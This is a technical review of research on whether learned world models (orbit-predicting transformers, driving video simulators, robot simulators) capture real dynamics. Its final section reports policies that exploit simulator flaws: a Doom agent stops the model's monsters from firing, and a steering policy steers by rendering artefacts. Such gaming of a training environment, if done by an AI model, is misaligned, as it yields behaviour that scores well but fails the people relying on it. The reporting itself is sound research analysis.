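The network was a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, which can use everything earlier in a sequence to predict the next item. Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens, the separate symbols that transformers usually work with, by dividing each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins. The network predicted the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word.

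The model's R² on new solar systems was above 0.9999. (R² is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for always guessing the average.) Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps. Vafa and colleagues didn't compare it with a constant-velocity prediction, but a straight line can't match the Earth's path over 100 weeks, in which it goes round the Sun almost twice.

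### Five formulas for gravity

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂, a distance r apart, as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues first trained the network further on the eight planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its forces at the remaining points were poor. A simple comparison method, which knew the true masses, positions and velocities and averaged the two most similar labelled points, did well with the same labels.

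A larger test used 10,000 solar systems and only the size of the force. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, because doubling the mass doubles both the force and the planet's resistance to it. No predictor could work out that mass from the orbit alone, which could have made the test unfair. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two labelled points from every test system, so that only distance changed the force within a system.

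They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the network's predictions.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

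Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the comparison method's predictions, so the search works when the forces are right.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The formulas may not support that conclusion. All five samples came from one network's predictions on one test set, and symbolic regression always returns a formula, so the five formulas could be poor fits to a single set of erratic predictions. The test does show that the network's forces don't follow Newton's law.

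The failure doesn't seem to come from the masses being hidden either. Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies closer in mass, both orbiting their common centre. The lighter body has the larger orbit, so the ratio of the masses can be worked out from the orbits. The search returned m₁/e^r, which at least weakens with distance but is still wrong.

### The inductive bias probe

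Force is only one quantity that depends on the state, and a network might fail on it for some incidental reason. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data leave several open. The test has four steps:

1. Propose a state, such as the masses, relative positions and velocities of the planets.
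2. Make many small data sets in which the label depends only on that state.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each data set.
4. Let each copy label new inputs, and check whether inputs with the same state get the same label and inputs with different states get different ones.

A small example shows how the scores work. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa compares the simplest test world to a frog that jumps along a row of lily pads and calls out each move. Suppose there are two pads and the frog starts on the left one. Four inputs then lead to two states. The calls "right, left" and "stay, stay" leave the frog on the left pad, while "right, stay" and "stay, right" leave it on the right pad.

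A coin toss gives each pad a label, 0 or 1, with a for the left pad's label and b for the right pad's. The learner trains on two examples, "right, left" with label a and "stay, right" with label b, and is then tested on "stay, stay" and "right, stay". A learner that keeps track of the frog answers a for "stay, stay" and b for "right, stay". A learner that goes by the first call swaps these answers, because "stay, stay" begins like "stay, right" and "right, stay" begins like "right, left". The table gives the averages over all the coin tosses.

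| Learner | Same pad, same label | Different pads, different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks the frog | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes by the first call | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memorizes the two examples, guesses the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both columns are necessary because a learner that always answers 0 gets a perfect score in the first. Even the learner that tracks the frog gets only 0.5 in the second, because the coin gives both pads the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

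The tested networks did well with few pads. With five, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time, but it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. It was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same next moves (0.46, against 0.63 for other pairs). This is a natural result of training on the next move, since such boards have the same correct answers.

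The state of an orbit is continuous, so the labels were weighted sums of the state's components. For the same reason, the probe compared distances instead of counting matches. Vafa and colleagues made 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones. It also did badly on an easier version with two labelled points from every orbit.

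A network can score poorly on the probe even when it has learned something useful about the state. Training on Othello games lowered the transformer's score for telling boards apart from 0.84 to 0.62 and left the other score unchanged. But the same training raised its accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75 to 96 per cent. Vafa and colleagues found that models with better probe scores tended to do better on such new tasks, though the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task.

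### What tokens did to the map

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept the negative result and look for its cause in how Vafa and colleagues set up the network. They first examine the tokens. Neighbouring bins are about 0.014 AU apart, but the network starts with an unrelated list of random numbers for each and has to learn from the data that they are close.

The network only partly discovered this. Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for a weighted sum of each bin's numbers that would recover its true coordinate. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit drawn with these recovered coordinates broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle. They argue that without a good map, the network can't compute the distance r, which it needs to compute the force.

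I would be wrong to infer from this that the network had no accurate map at all.

The model's forecasts were too accurate for that, and Liu and colleagues concede that it might store positions in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

They studied the effect of bin size on a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth in a sine wave. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map was roughly

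1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

so doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. At 7,000 bins, adding data brought smaller and smaller gains. Cutting the number to 128 helped far more, at the price of coarser positions.

The other solution is to give the network plain coordinates and train it on squared error. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason, which was that small errors built up during rollouts until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, plain coordinates worked better than tokens at every training set size they tried.

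### Two positions or a hundred

Even then, the network didn't settle on Newton's law. That depended on its context, meaning how many past positions it could use.

Newton's law needs only two. Let x(t) be the planet's position at step t, v(t) its velocity, a(t) its acceleration and h the length of a step. For a short step, the positions just after and just before are

x(t+1) ≈ x(t) + h v(t) + ½h² a(t)

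x(t−1) ≈ x(t) − h v(t) + ½h² a(t)

Adding the two lines cancels the velocity, which leaves

x(t+1) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t−1) + h² a(t)

The first two terms on the right are the constant-velocity forecast. The last term corrects for gravity. The acceleration a(t) = −GM x(t)/r³, where M is the sun's mass, depends only on the planet's current position. If GM is known, two positions are enough to predict the next one, and the network only has to learn the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass.

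Take a circular orbit of radius 1 with GM = 1 and h = 0.2, the step that Liu and colleagues used. The planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987) and is now at (1, 0). Constant velocity puts it next at (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity adds 0.04 × (−1, 0), which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987), so the correction makes the error about 300 times smaller. (The formula is much less accurate when a planet swings close to the sun, where the acceleration changes a lot within one step.)

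With a long context there is another method. Every point on a Kepler ellipse satisfies

r = p − A₁x − A₂y

where x and y are now the planet's two coordinates, p sets the size of the orbit, and A₁ and A₂ describe how stretched it is and which way it points. Three positions fix the three unknowns, and further positions average out the noise. Kepler's other laws then give the timing. The two-position method has no such protection, because it subtracts one noisy position from twice another.

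Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths on simulated orbits around a sun of fixed mass. They then used linear probes, which fit a weighted sum of a network's internal activity to a chosen quantity. With a context length of 2, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With a context length of 100, R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. Context lengths in between gave intermediate results. In this experiment, the long-context networks made more accurate forecasts but represented the force less exactly.

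Part of the 0.999 may come from arithmetic. Rearranging the formula above gives h²a(t) = x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1), so any layer that holds the two input positions and a good forecast of the next one also contains the components of the force, as a weighted sum of those positions. The probes also recovered the size of the force, which is better evidence because it isn't a weighted sum of positions.

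The derivation also suggests why forces were hard to recover from the original data. For the Earth and a one-week step, h²a is about 0.0145 AU, almost exactly the width of one bin. At Neptune's distance it is about a thousandth of a bin. Rounding therefore hides most of the force's effect on any three neighbouring positions. With six-month steps, the short-step formula is useless for the Earth because the planet moves to the other side of the Sun between positions. The network therefore had to combine many positions to predict well.

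### How much of the law went into the repair

The short-context network was trained only to predict the next position, so training a model to predict doesn't always cause the failure that Vafa and colleagues found. Earlier work also suggests this. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark found that transformers trained on a simple oscillator appear to predict its motion with the matrix exponential, a standard method for calculating how such a system changes over time.

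But the choice of two positions came from already knowing the law. Two positions suit a law in which acceleration depends on the current position, and someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know whether to allow two, three or fifty. Choosing the context length with the lowest prediction error wouldn't have led them to two either, since longer contexts scored better. The conference abstract of *From Kepler to Newton* says that the built-in assumptions "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". That is fair in one respect, because the assumptions didn't include the inverse-square relationship. Vafa and colleagues cite a stronger case of built-in knowledge, in which a graph neural network recovered the law of gravity after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.

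The repair also depends on the sun's mass being fixed. Vafa and colleagues used stars with masses from 0.5 to 5. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity, but the strength of its star's pull depends on GM, and estimating that requires a third position. So a context of 2 couldn't have solved the original problem, even with perfect coordinates.

Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the original test, in which networks are trained further to output forces. A probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use properly. For example, *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) constructs a model of a pole balanced on a cart. Probes read the state perfectly from this model, although its dynamics are wrong. The short-context network might also do badly on new tasks.

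*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (Guo and Liu, 2026) provides evidence that this kind of repair works beyond orbits. A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its neighbours'. The networks received eight frames produced by an unfamiliar rule and had to predict the next eight with every cell correct. A small transformer did this in 25.8 per cent of cases. When Guo and Liu attached to each cell a copy of its neighbourhood in the previous frame, the figure rose to 99.9 per cent.

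Here the network had to work out each new rule, which makes the result stronger than the one for a single fixed sun. The researchers still supplied the fact that the rule was local in space and time. A larger transformer reached 85.6 per cent without this information, so the information mainly made learning reliable. The larger transformer's result also counts against the conference abstract's claim that the correct model is "impossible to learn" without such assumptions.

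### Are ellipses a shortcut?

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a post about the orbit paper, Liu argues that world models "are not unique" and that a network that fits ellipses has a valid world model. Vafa himself says in the MIT article that Kepler's and Newton's models worked equally well on the one task, but that Newton's ideas had the advantage of carrying over to other tasks.

Unlike the colour cue in the ball experiments, the ellipse follows exactly from the force law for one planet and one sun, so Kepler's and Newton's theories agree on every such orbit. The ellipse is also more general than a curve fitted to the data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts Kepler's compact geometry with an imagined 17th-century neural network that fits a smooth path to each planet's recorded positions. Such a path can't be used to predict the motion of a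 planet outside the record, whereas Kepler's laws and three numbers can describe any planet's orbit.

Real orbits are only approximately elliptical. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) recovered Kepler's laws from the computed paths of 308 asteroids. These paths account for the pull of the other bodies in the Solar System, so the pattern is strong enough to find in realistic data. *Neural Network Perturbation Theory (NNPT)* (2025) starts from the exact ellipse for the Earth and trains a network only on the small departures that Jupiter causes. Ellipses do not work at all for several bodies of similar mass, whose motion can be chaotic. Liu accepts this and suggests training on more varied systems, which would reward a rule that covers all of them.

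A push would distinguish between the two theories without adding another body. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 suddenly gains 10 per cent in speed, so that its new orbit reaches a distance of about 1.53. A network that computes forces from two positions could predict the new orbit once both positions came from after the push. A network that fits an ellipse to 100 positions would still have many points from the old circle in its context, and might continue that circle for some time. Neither team reports a test like this. If the sun lost half its mass instead, both networks could fail, because GM never changed in Liu and colleagues' training data.

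By the definition used here, fitting ellipses is a rival theory for undisturbed planets, but it becomes a shortcut once the task includes pushes or other strong pulls. This applies to the long-context networks that Liu and colleagues trained. Liu and colleagues didn't show that Vafa and colleagues' network was fitting ellipses, and ellipses alone wouldn't explain why it predicted forces badly. Kepler's laws imply that a planet's acceleration is 4π²a³/(T²r²), where a is now half the length of the ellipse and T is the time for one orbit. A network with ready access to r and two labelled forces per system could have used this formula to predict the remaining forces correctly.

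## Driving and robot simulators that follow a command but not its consequences

Most of what a driver will do in the next half-second is predictable from the car's recent motion. Driving policies are programs that learn to steer and brake by imitating recorded human drivers. A policy can predict the driver's next action quite accurately by continuing the car's past motion, without learning how drivers respond to the road. *Does the Action Matter?* (Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo, 2026) recounts that Codevilla, Santana and colleagues described this as the inertia problem in 2019, and Wen, Lin and colleagues as the copycat problem in 2020.

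Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and the recording has five frames per second. In 149 of the 150 frames, the right action is to stay still, as it was in the frame before. A policy that always repeats the last action is right 99.3 per cent of the time, and it never drives off when the light turns green. (Copying the last frame of a video works for the same reason.)

Learned driving simulators can have the reverse problem of ignoring the command. They receive the car's action as an input and should predict what the camera will see as a result. But if past motion already reveals the action, a simulator can forecast recorded drives well without using that input.

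### When the history gives away the plan

A self-driving system could use such a simulator to compare plans, for example to see how the road ahead would look if the car slowed down. Let H be the history of past frames, p the plan and F(H, p) the forecast. Feng and Ao (2026), in *Driving World Models Move the Camera, Not the Scene*, consider what happens if the plan in every recorded drive follows from the history, so that p = π(H). They define a second predictor that discards the plan it receives and puts the usual one in its place:

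F̃(H, p) = F(H, π(H))

The replacement changes nothing on recorded drives, so the two predictors have the same error there. They differ only on plans the driver didn't follow, which are the plans a simulator is needed to test.

Real recordings come close to meeting this condition. On KITTI, a collection of drives recorded with cameras and a laser scanner, past speed predicts the speed over the next 2.4 seconds with an R² of 0.90. That leaves a tenth of the variation unexplained, which gives training only a little reason to use the plan. *World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for robots: if the data contain only one action for each situation, a model that ignores actions can fit the outcomes as well as any other. The paper adds that a trained network might still learn about other actions from related situations. Recorded data therefore allow this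 shortcut, but a test is needed to show whether a model takes it.

### Real outcomes of plans that nobody drove

Such a test requires knowing what the camera would have seen under a different plan. Feng and Ao noticed that ordinary recordings already contain some of these outcomes.

For a change of speed, they retime the recording. At half speed, the car would take until step 24 to reach the place it actually reached at step 12, so the frame and laser scan from step 12 show what the slower car would have found there. This works only for things that don't move, because other traffic would be in a different place by then. For a sideways shift, they use the second camera of a stereo pair, which records at the same instant and, on KITTI, sits 0.54 metres to the right of the first. Moving the camera sideways by B metres shifts a point Z metres away by fB/Z pixels in the image, where f is the focal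 length in pixels. If f is 700, a tree 10 metres away shifts by 38 pixels and one 40 metres away by 9.

They then measure how much of the real change appears in the forecast. For a fixed point in the scene, let Δd be the true difference in its distance from the camera under two plans, and Δd̂ the difference between the two forecasts. The scene response is

α = Σ Δd̂ Δd / Σ (Δd)²

with the sums running over laser points within 25 metres. Suppose a parked car is 20 metres ahead. After one second at 10 metres per second it is 10 metres away, and at half speed it would be 15 metres away, so Δd is 5. If the forecasts put it at 10 and 11 metres, Δd̂ is 1 and the response is 0.2. A model that ignores the plan scores 0.

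A separate network estimates distances in the forecast frames, and it underestimates differences in depth. Real video therefore scores only about 0.7 for changes of speed, which is the baseline for the models on that test. The sideways test measures motion in the picture directly, and real video scores 0.99 on it. The table shows the results for five released models on KITTI, with both scores where Feng and Ao ran the sideways test twice with different random noise.

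| Model | Length of camera path at half speed (1 = as commanded) | Scene response, half speed | Scene response, 1.5 times the speed | Response to sideways shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivingWorld | 1.02 | 0.17 | 0.08 | −0.30, −0.15 |
| Vista | 0.53 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Epona | 1.18 | 0.18 | 0.16 | −0.03, −0.02 |
| Orbis 2 | 1.42 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| GEM | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
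| Real video | 1 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.99 |

At half speed, DrivingWorld's camera covers almost exactly the commanded distance, but the distances to objects change by only about a quarter as much as in real video. Feng and Ao compare the effect to a scene that travels along with the camera. The negative scores for the sideways shift mean that the picture moved the wrong way. A simple geometric baseline did much better than any of the models on changes of speed, scoring 0.54 at half speed and 0.39 at the higher speed. It recalculates the estimated distances in the last real frame for the planned camera position, with no learning about motion.

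The fault also affects the gap to the nearest obstacle in the car's path, which is the most important quantity for a planner. The forecast change in this gap was 0.50 to 0.63 of the true change for real video and at most 0.14 for Orbis 2 and DrivingWorld. A planner that relied on the forecasts for these two models would treat braking as having little effect on the gap.

### Why the usual score misses the fault

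Researchers usually test whether a driving simulator follows a commanded path by estimating the camera's path from the generated video and comparing the two. The average distance between them is called the average displacement error. Video from a single camera doesn't determine absolute distances, so some versions of the test first rescale the estimated path to fit the commanded one as closely as possible.

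On a straight road, rescaling removes the effect of speed altogether. If the plan is to drive 12 metres and the generated car drives 24, halving its path reduces the error to zero.

Feng and Ao confirmed this with real videos, which they retimed so that the car carried out a known fraction of a speed command. The scene response rose in proportion to that fraction, but the rescaled error used to evaluate Orbis 2 did not fall. Without rescaling, the error fell from 4.6 metres to 0.5. The evidence shows that the rescaled error does not distinguish a video that follows the command from one that ignores it. At half speed, the error of the video that ignored the command was 0.91 times that of the one that followed it, with an uncertainty range of 0.77 to 1.06, so Feng and Ao's claim that the former scores better is too strong. Across 15 models, including versions that Feng and Ao had trained further,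 the rescaled error was also nearly unrelated to the scene response.

### Where the plan gets lost

To locate the fault, Feng and Ao changed one part of DrivingWorld at a time. On the 32 situations they used, the unmodified model had a half-speed response of 0.19, compared with 0.72 for real video. Encoding and decoding real future frames with the model gave 0.65, so the encoder was not losing the information. Changing how the model picks among possible outputs raised the response to 0.21 at best.

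The response rose to 0.61 when they replaced the frames in the model's context, at every step, with real frames from the half-speed drive. It stayed at 0.61 when they kept those frames but gave the model a plan to drive at the recorded speed. Epona behaved the same way. Both models can generate a scene that changes at the right rate, but they take that rate from the preceding frames and make almost no use of the plan. The half-speed frames already showed the speed, so the plan was redundant, as it had been in training.

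Copying past motion, known as the copycat problem, seems to explain some of this behavior but not all of it. Feng and Ao also gave models a history played at half or 1.5 times normal speed, without changing the plan. The length of DrivingWorld's camera path changed by about a third, roughly as much as when the plan changed. The altered history didn't affect Epona's forecasts, yet its scenes responded to plans no better.

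Training on examples in which the history doesn't reveal the plan only partly solves the problem, which suggests that the recordings aren't the only cause. Feng and Ao made such examples by pairing a real history with the retimed future for a different speed. In one experiment with Orbis 2, past motion then predicted the distance travelled with an R² of 0.44, down from 0.95. The generated camera followed the plan much better, but across all the versions they trained, the scene response reached at most about half that of real video.

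How the model receives the plan also matters. Feng and Ao trained a small network to forecast distances from retimed examples. Its response to the plan was 0.05 when it received the plan as a short list of numbers, and 0.79 when it received a map of distances already recalculated for the planned camera position. The map made the task easier because it contains much of the answer. A list of numbers is the same for the whole picture, but the change it should cause differs at every pixel and depends on how far away each object is. A network has to learn that relationship, and with a few hundred examples of changed plans, Epona memorized the individual changes instead.

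### A repair that moves the pixels

Since the plan has little effect as an ordinary input, Feng and Ao apply it outside the model. Their method, ReTime-Compose, needs no further training:

1. The simulator generates one rollout at the recorded speed.
2. Another network estimates the distances and camera positions in that rollout.
3. For each position in the new plan, the method takes the five nearest frames and moves their pixels to where they would appear from that position.
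4. It takes other vehicles from the frame for the correct moment, so that they don't slow down whenever the car does.
5. The simulator fills in whatever the moved pixels leave uncovered.

Feng and Ao tested the final version on 80 situations from 25 KITTI drives that they had not used before. For the sideways shift, the response was 0.96 to 0.97. At half speed it was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for unmodified Epona and 0.27 for replaying Epona's recorded-speed rollout more slowly. At 1.5 times the speed it was 0.24, compared with 0.20 for unmodified Epona and 0.13 for replaying the rollout faster. The improvement over replaying the rollout is less certain than it appears, because when they measured motion in the picture instead of estimated distance, the gain passed the test they had set in advance at the higher speed but not at half speed.

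The method works only if the rollout passes through the planned positions. GEM's rollout, for example, was too short for plans that speed up. For a shift of 3.5 metres, about the width of a lane, the sideways response fell to between 0.63 and 0.77. Neither the tests nor the repair covers turns or the reactions of other drivers. Processing one situation takes up to 12 minutes on a desktop graphics card.

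ReTime-Compose also doesn't change how the model itself interprets the plan. When Feng and Ao let the simulator redraw the parts that the moved pixels had covered, the half-speed response fell by 0.20 on their validation set. The combined system responds better to changed plans because its designers supplied the geometry, much as the short-context planetary networks improved once researchers chose the right number of positions for them.

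### What a wrong action does to a forecast

Some driving models depend heavily on their action input. Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo trained small networks to predict a map that labels each pixel as road, car, pole and so on, using four past maps and the car's speed and rate of turn. One version received no action, another received the action as extra input channels, and a third used it to adjust the network's internal signals at every level, a technique called FiLM.

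They then replaced the future action with one from a different drive and left the past unchanged. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure the average overlap between predicted and true regions about 0.6 seconds ahead. Cityscapes and BDD100K are collections of driving video.

| Model | Cityscapes, true action | Cityscapes, swapped action | BDD100K, true action | BDD100K, swapped action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
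| Copy of the last map | 40.8 | 40.8 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| No action | 57.0 | 57.0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Extra input channels | 59.1 | 44.4 | 45.2 | 40.7 |
| FiLM | 59.5 | 36.3 | 45.6 | 38.6 |

Knowing the true action adds at most 2.5 points, because the history reveals most of it. A wrong action lowers the score by up to 23 points and can make the forecast worse than a copy of the last map. The two versions that receive an action are almost equally accurate on real drives, yet FiLM's score falls about 1.6 times as far as the other version's when the action is wrong. This is a practical example of the plan-blind argument, since accuracy on recorded drives is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a different action.

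To check the method, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo built an artificial driving scene in which the future action differed from the past one in 70 per cent of cases. The network that received the action through FiLM scored 88.0, compared with 60.0 for the network without an action. Networks depended on the action about equally with either way of supplying it. A control network trained with randomly swapped actions learned to ignore them, and its score changed by no more than 0.02 when the actions changed.

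These results don't contradict those of Feng and Ao. A large drop in the score shows that the forecast changed, but not that the change was correct, because there is no recording of what the swapped action would have led to. Swapped actions can also be impossible, such as high speed immediately after a standstill, and a network may produce nonsense when given one. Setting the turn rate to zero, a milder change, still lowered the score by 7 to 8 points on Cityscapes. On BDD100K it lowered the score by less than half a point, partly because the cars there were driving almost straight in 90 per cent of the examples. The networks are also much smaller than the video generators Feng and Ao tested, and they forecast only a fraction of a second ahead.

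### Robot arms and the objects they handle

Researchers can record what really happens after a robot carries out a series of commands. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such recordings of robots picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers to test simulators. A simulator receives the first frame and the commands that the real robot carried out, and its video is compared with the recording. The main test episodes last about two minutes, and roughly 40 per cent of the attempts in them fail.

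All seven simulators tracked the robot's arm, or in some tests a human hand, better than the object it was handling. Over the first 30 seconds on one of the robots, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the arm's position and 45.4 for the object's, while IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. This is roughly what one would expect if the models had learned to draw the commanded motion but not the physics of contact, because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the object's path depends on grip, friction and exactly where the fingers touch it.

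A simulator can therefore draw the arm well and still get the outcome wrong. In one of Duan and colleagues' examples, the real gripper closes without catching the fruit, but the simulated gripper picks it up. In another, the simulated arm follows the real arm's path closely (80.8 out of 100), but the drawer that the real robot shut stays open in the simulation. Models can also rank differently on the two abilities. On commands from an automatic policy, GE-Sim 2.0 beat IRASim by 78.7 to 51.6 at placing the arm and objects, but IRASim scored slightly higher on outcomes, 62.2 to 57.0. The margins of error on the outcome scores are about 7 points, so that difference could be chance.

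In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared robot models' predictions with a copy of the first frame. They simulated grasps that were slightly off target, tilted or badly timed, so that the object often slid, tipped or slipped out. They measured the average error, in pixels, of points on the object and on the gripper over 16 frames. The table shows their results as skill scores, where 0 means no better than the copy. "After" refers to models they trained further on simulated successes and failures, with extra loss terms for the contact region and for tracking points on the object's surface.

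| Model | Object, before | Object, after | Gripper, before | Gripper, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | −0.02 | −0.24 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| LingBot-VA | −0.02 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.76 |
| Cosmos3 Edge | 0.10 | – | 0.22 | – |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Cosmos3 Super | 0.08 | – | 0.33 | – |

Before the extra training, only the Cosmos models followed the gripper noticeably better than a still picture, and even they barely beat it on the object. DreamDojo and LingBot-VA failed at both, so they may have been unable to handle this simulated robot. The training helped two of the three models, but it made DreamDojo's object forecasts worse while improving its gripper forecasts.

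Zhao and colleagues also tested how well Cosmos3 Nano predicted the difference in outcome between two runs that began with the same picture but continued with different commands. Across 100 such pairs, its error was about a fifth larger than if it had predicted no difference before the extra training, and about a third smaller afterwards.

### Are successful demonstrations to blame?

Robot training data consists mostly of successful attempts. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model trained on such data learns to expect success from the look of the scene, and that this expectation overrides the commands. The paper calls the result optimism bias and defines it as the share of cases in which a model predicts success for actions that lead to failure.

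Some evidence supports this explanation by showing that the training data affected the models' accuracy. Zhao and colleagues trained one copy of Cosmos3 Nano only on successful holds and another on an equal mixture of successful holds and failed grasps in which the gripper had closed. The mixture reduced the object error on failed grasps of that kind from 12.8 to 10.5 pixels, but the copy trained only on successes was slightly better on successful holds.

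But the lack of failures explains only part of the problem. The original model's error across the whole test was 9.1 pixels. Training on successful holds alone reduced it to 7.7, and training on failures as well reduced it to 7.1. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore didn't require failed grasps, and probably came from the model adapting to the simulator's robot and objects. Duan and colleagues' results also suggest that a lack of failures isn't the whole problem. About 20 per cent of the attempts in the training data for their main robot were failed or clumsy, yet models trained on that data still predicted objects poorly.

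Xu and colleagues tested the explanation more directly with Cosmos Policy, a robot model that also predicts a value from 0 to 1 for how well an action will turn out. They ran altered versions of successful demonstrations in a simulator to find out which ones really failed. On one group of tasks, the model gave 79 per cent of the failures a value above 0.5, which looks like strong optimism. On another group, it did so for only 2.5 per cent of the failures, but it also gave low values to 99.7 per cent of the successes. (Values are lower when the reward is further away, which may explain the low values on longer tasks.)

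A clearer measure, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, is the probability that a randomly chosen success receives a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. This was between 0.46 and 0.52 on all four groups of tasks, where guessing gives 0.5. The model's basic fault was that it could not tell good actions from bad ones, and the task determined whether this appeared as optimism or pessimism.

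To correct this, Xu and colleagues collected examples in which the same situation led to different outcomes. They took a successful demonstration and changed the commands from a chosen moment on, for instance by loosening the grip or letting go early. They ran the altered commands and trained the model on both the failures and the successes. On the first group of tasks, the share of failures with values above 0.5 fell from 80 per cent to between 30 and 43 per cent in four training runs.

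The next experiment compared two kinds of failure, using 140 examples of each and the same successful runs. One set came from altered demonstrations and the other from new attempts by the robot's policy. Training on the altered demonstrations produced an average gap of 0.124 between the values of successes and failures. Training on the policy's own failures produced a gap of 0.014, only slightly above the 0.003 from training on the original data. Repeating the failures already in the original data also had almost no effect.

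This fits the argument about plans and histories better than the idea that models have seen too few failures. A failure that starts from a different position can teach a model to associate that position with failing. An altered demonstration is identical to the successful one up to the change, so only the commands can explain the different result. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two sets also differed in what went wrong and when, and the altered demonstrations resembled the test cases, which Xu and colleagues had made the same way.

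The method also reduced false predictions of success for a real robot arm that moved a cup. The test compared the predicted pictures with recordings of success and failure. After training only on successes, 27 of 30 predictions for failing actions were closer to the recordings of success, compared with 10 of 30 after training on altered demonstrations. Human judges counted fewer false successes than this comparison did, but they also found a decrease. Better predictions did not make the robots better at their tasks, however. Cosmos Policy's success rate in simulation was 96.6 per cent after training on altered demonstrations and 96.8 per cent after the same amount of training on the original data.

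### Policies that exploit a simulator's flaws

These errors become more serious when a policy trains inside the simulator. Training reinforces whatever scores well there, including actions that work only because the simulator is wrong. For example, if the simulator turns missed grasps into successful ones, training does not teach the robot to aim.

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a learned model of a level from the video game *Doom*. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, so it did well in the model but badly in the real game. Making the model's predictions more random made the flaw harder to exploit.

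Driving simulators can have subtler flaws of this kind. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators that comma.ai uses to train the steering policy of its driver-assistance system. One takes a recorded frame, estimates the distance to everything in it and redraws the scene from the simulated car's position. The redrawn picture contains smears and gaps, which get worse the further the simulated car is from where the human driver was.

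The policy learned to use these defects. During training, the correct action is usually one that brings the car back towards a path like the human driver's, and the defects show how far the car is from that path. The policy can therefore steer by the smears instead of the lane markings, which doesn't work on a real road, where there are no smears. Goff and colleagues call this cheating, or shortcut learning. To counter it, they add noise to the output of the network that processes the pictures, which limits the output to about 700 bits of information. The limit is meant to stop the output from carrying information about the defects as well as the road. They don't report results for a policy trained without this limit, so it isn't clear how much it helps.

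The other simulator is a video diffusion model that generates each new frame from the earlier frames and the car's position. It has a milder form of the weakness that Feng and Ao measured. When Goff and colleagues commanded the car to drift half a metre to one side, the car in the generated video drifted in the correct direction, but by less than half a metre. A policy that trains on such video gets frames that place the car closer to the middle of the lane than it is supposed to be.

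Even so, policies trained in either simulator drove much better than one trained only to imitate recordings. In tests in a separate hand-built simulator, the imitation policy settled into a good lane position in 5 of 24 tests and completed 8 of 20 lane changes. The other two policies passed all 24 lane position tests. The one from the redrawing simulator completed all 20 lane changes, and the one from the video model completed 19. However, the imitation policy was the most accurate of the three at predicting what human drivers did next in recorded drives.

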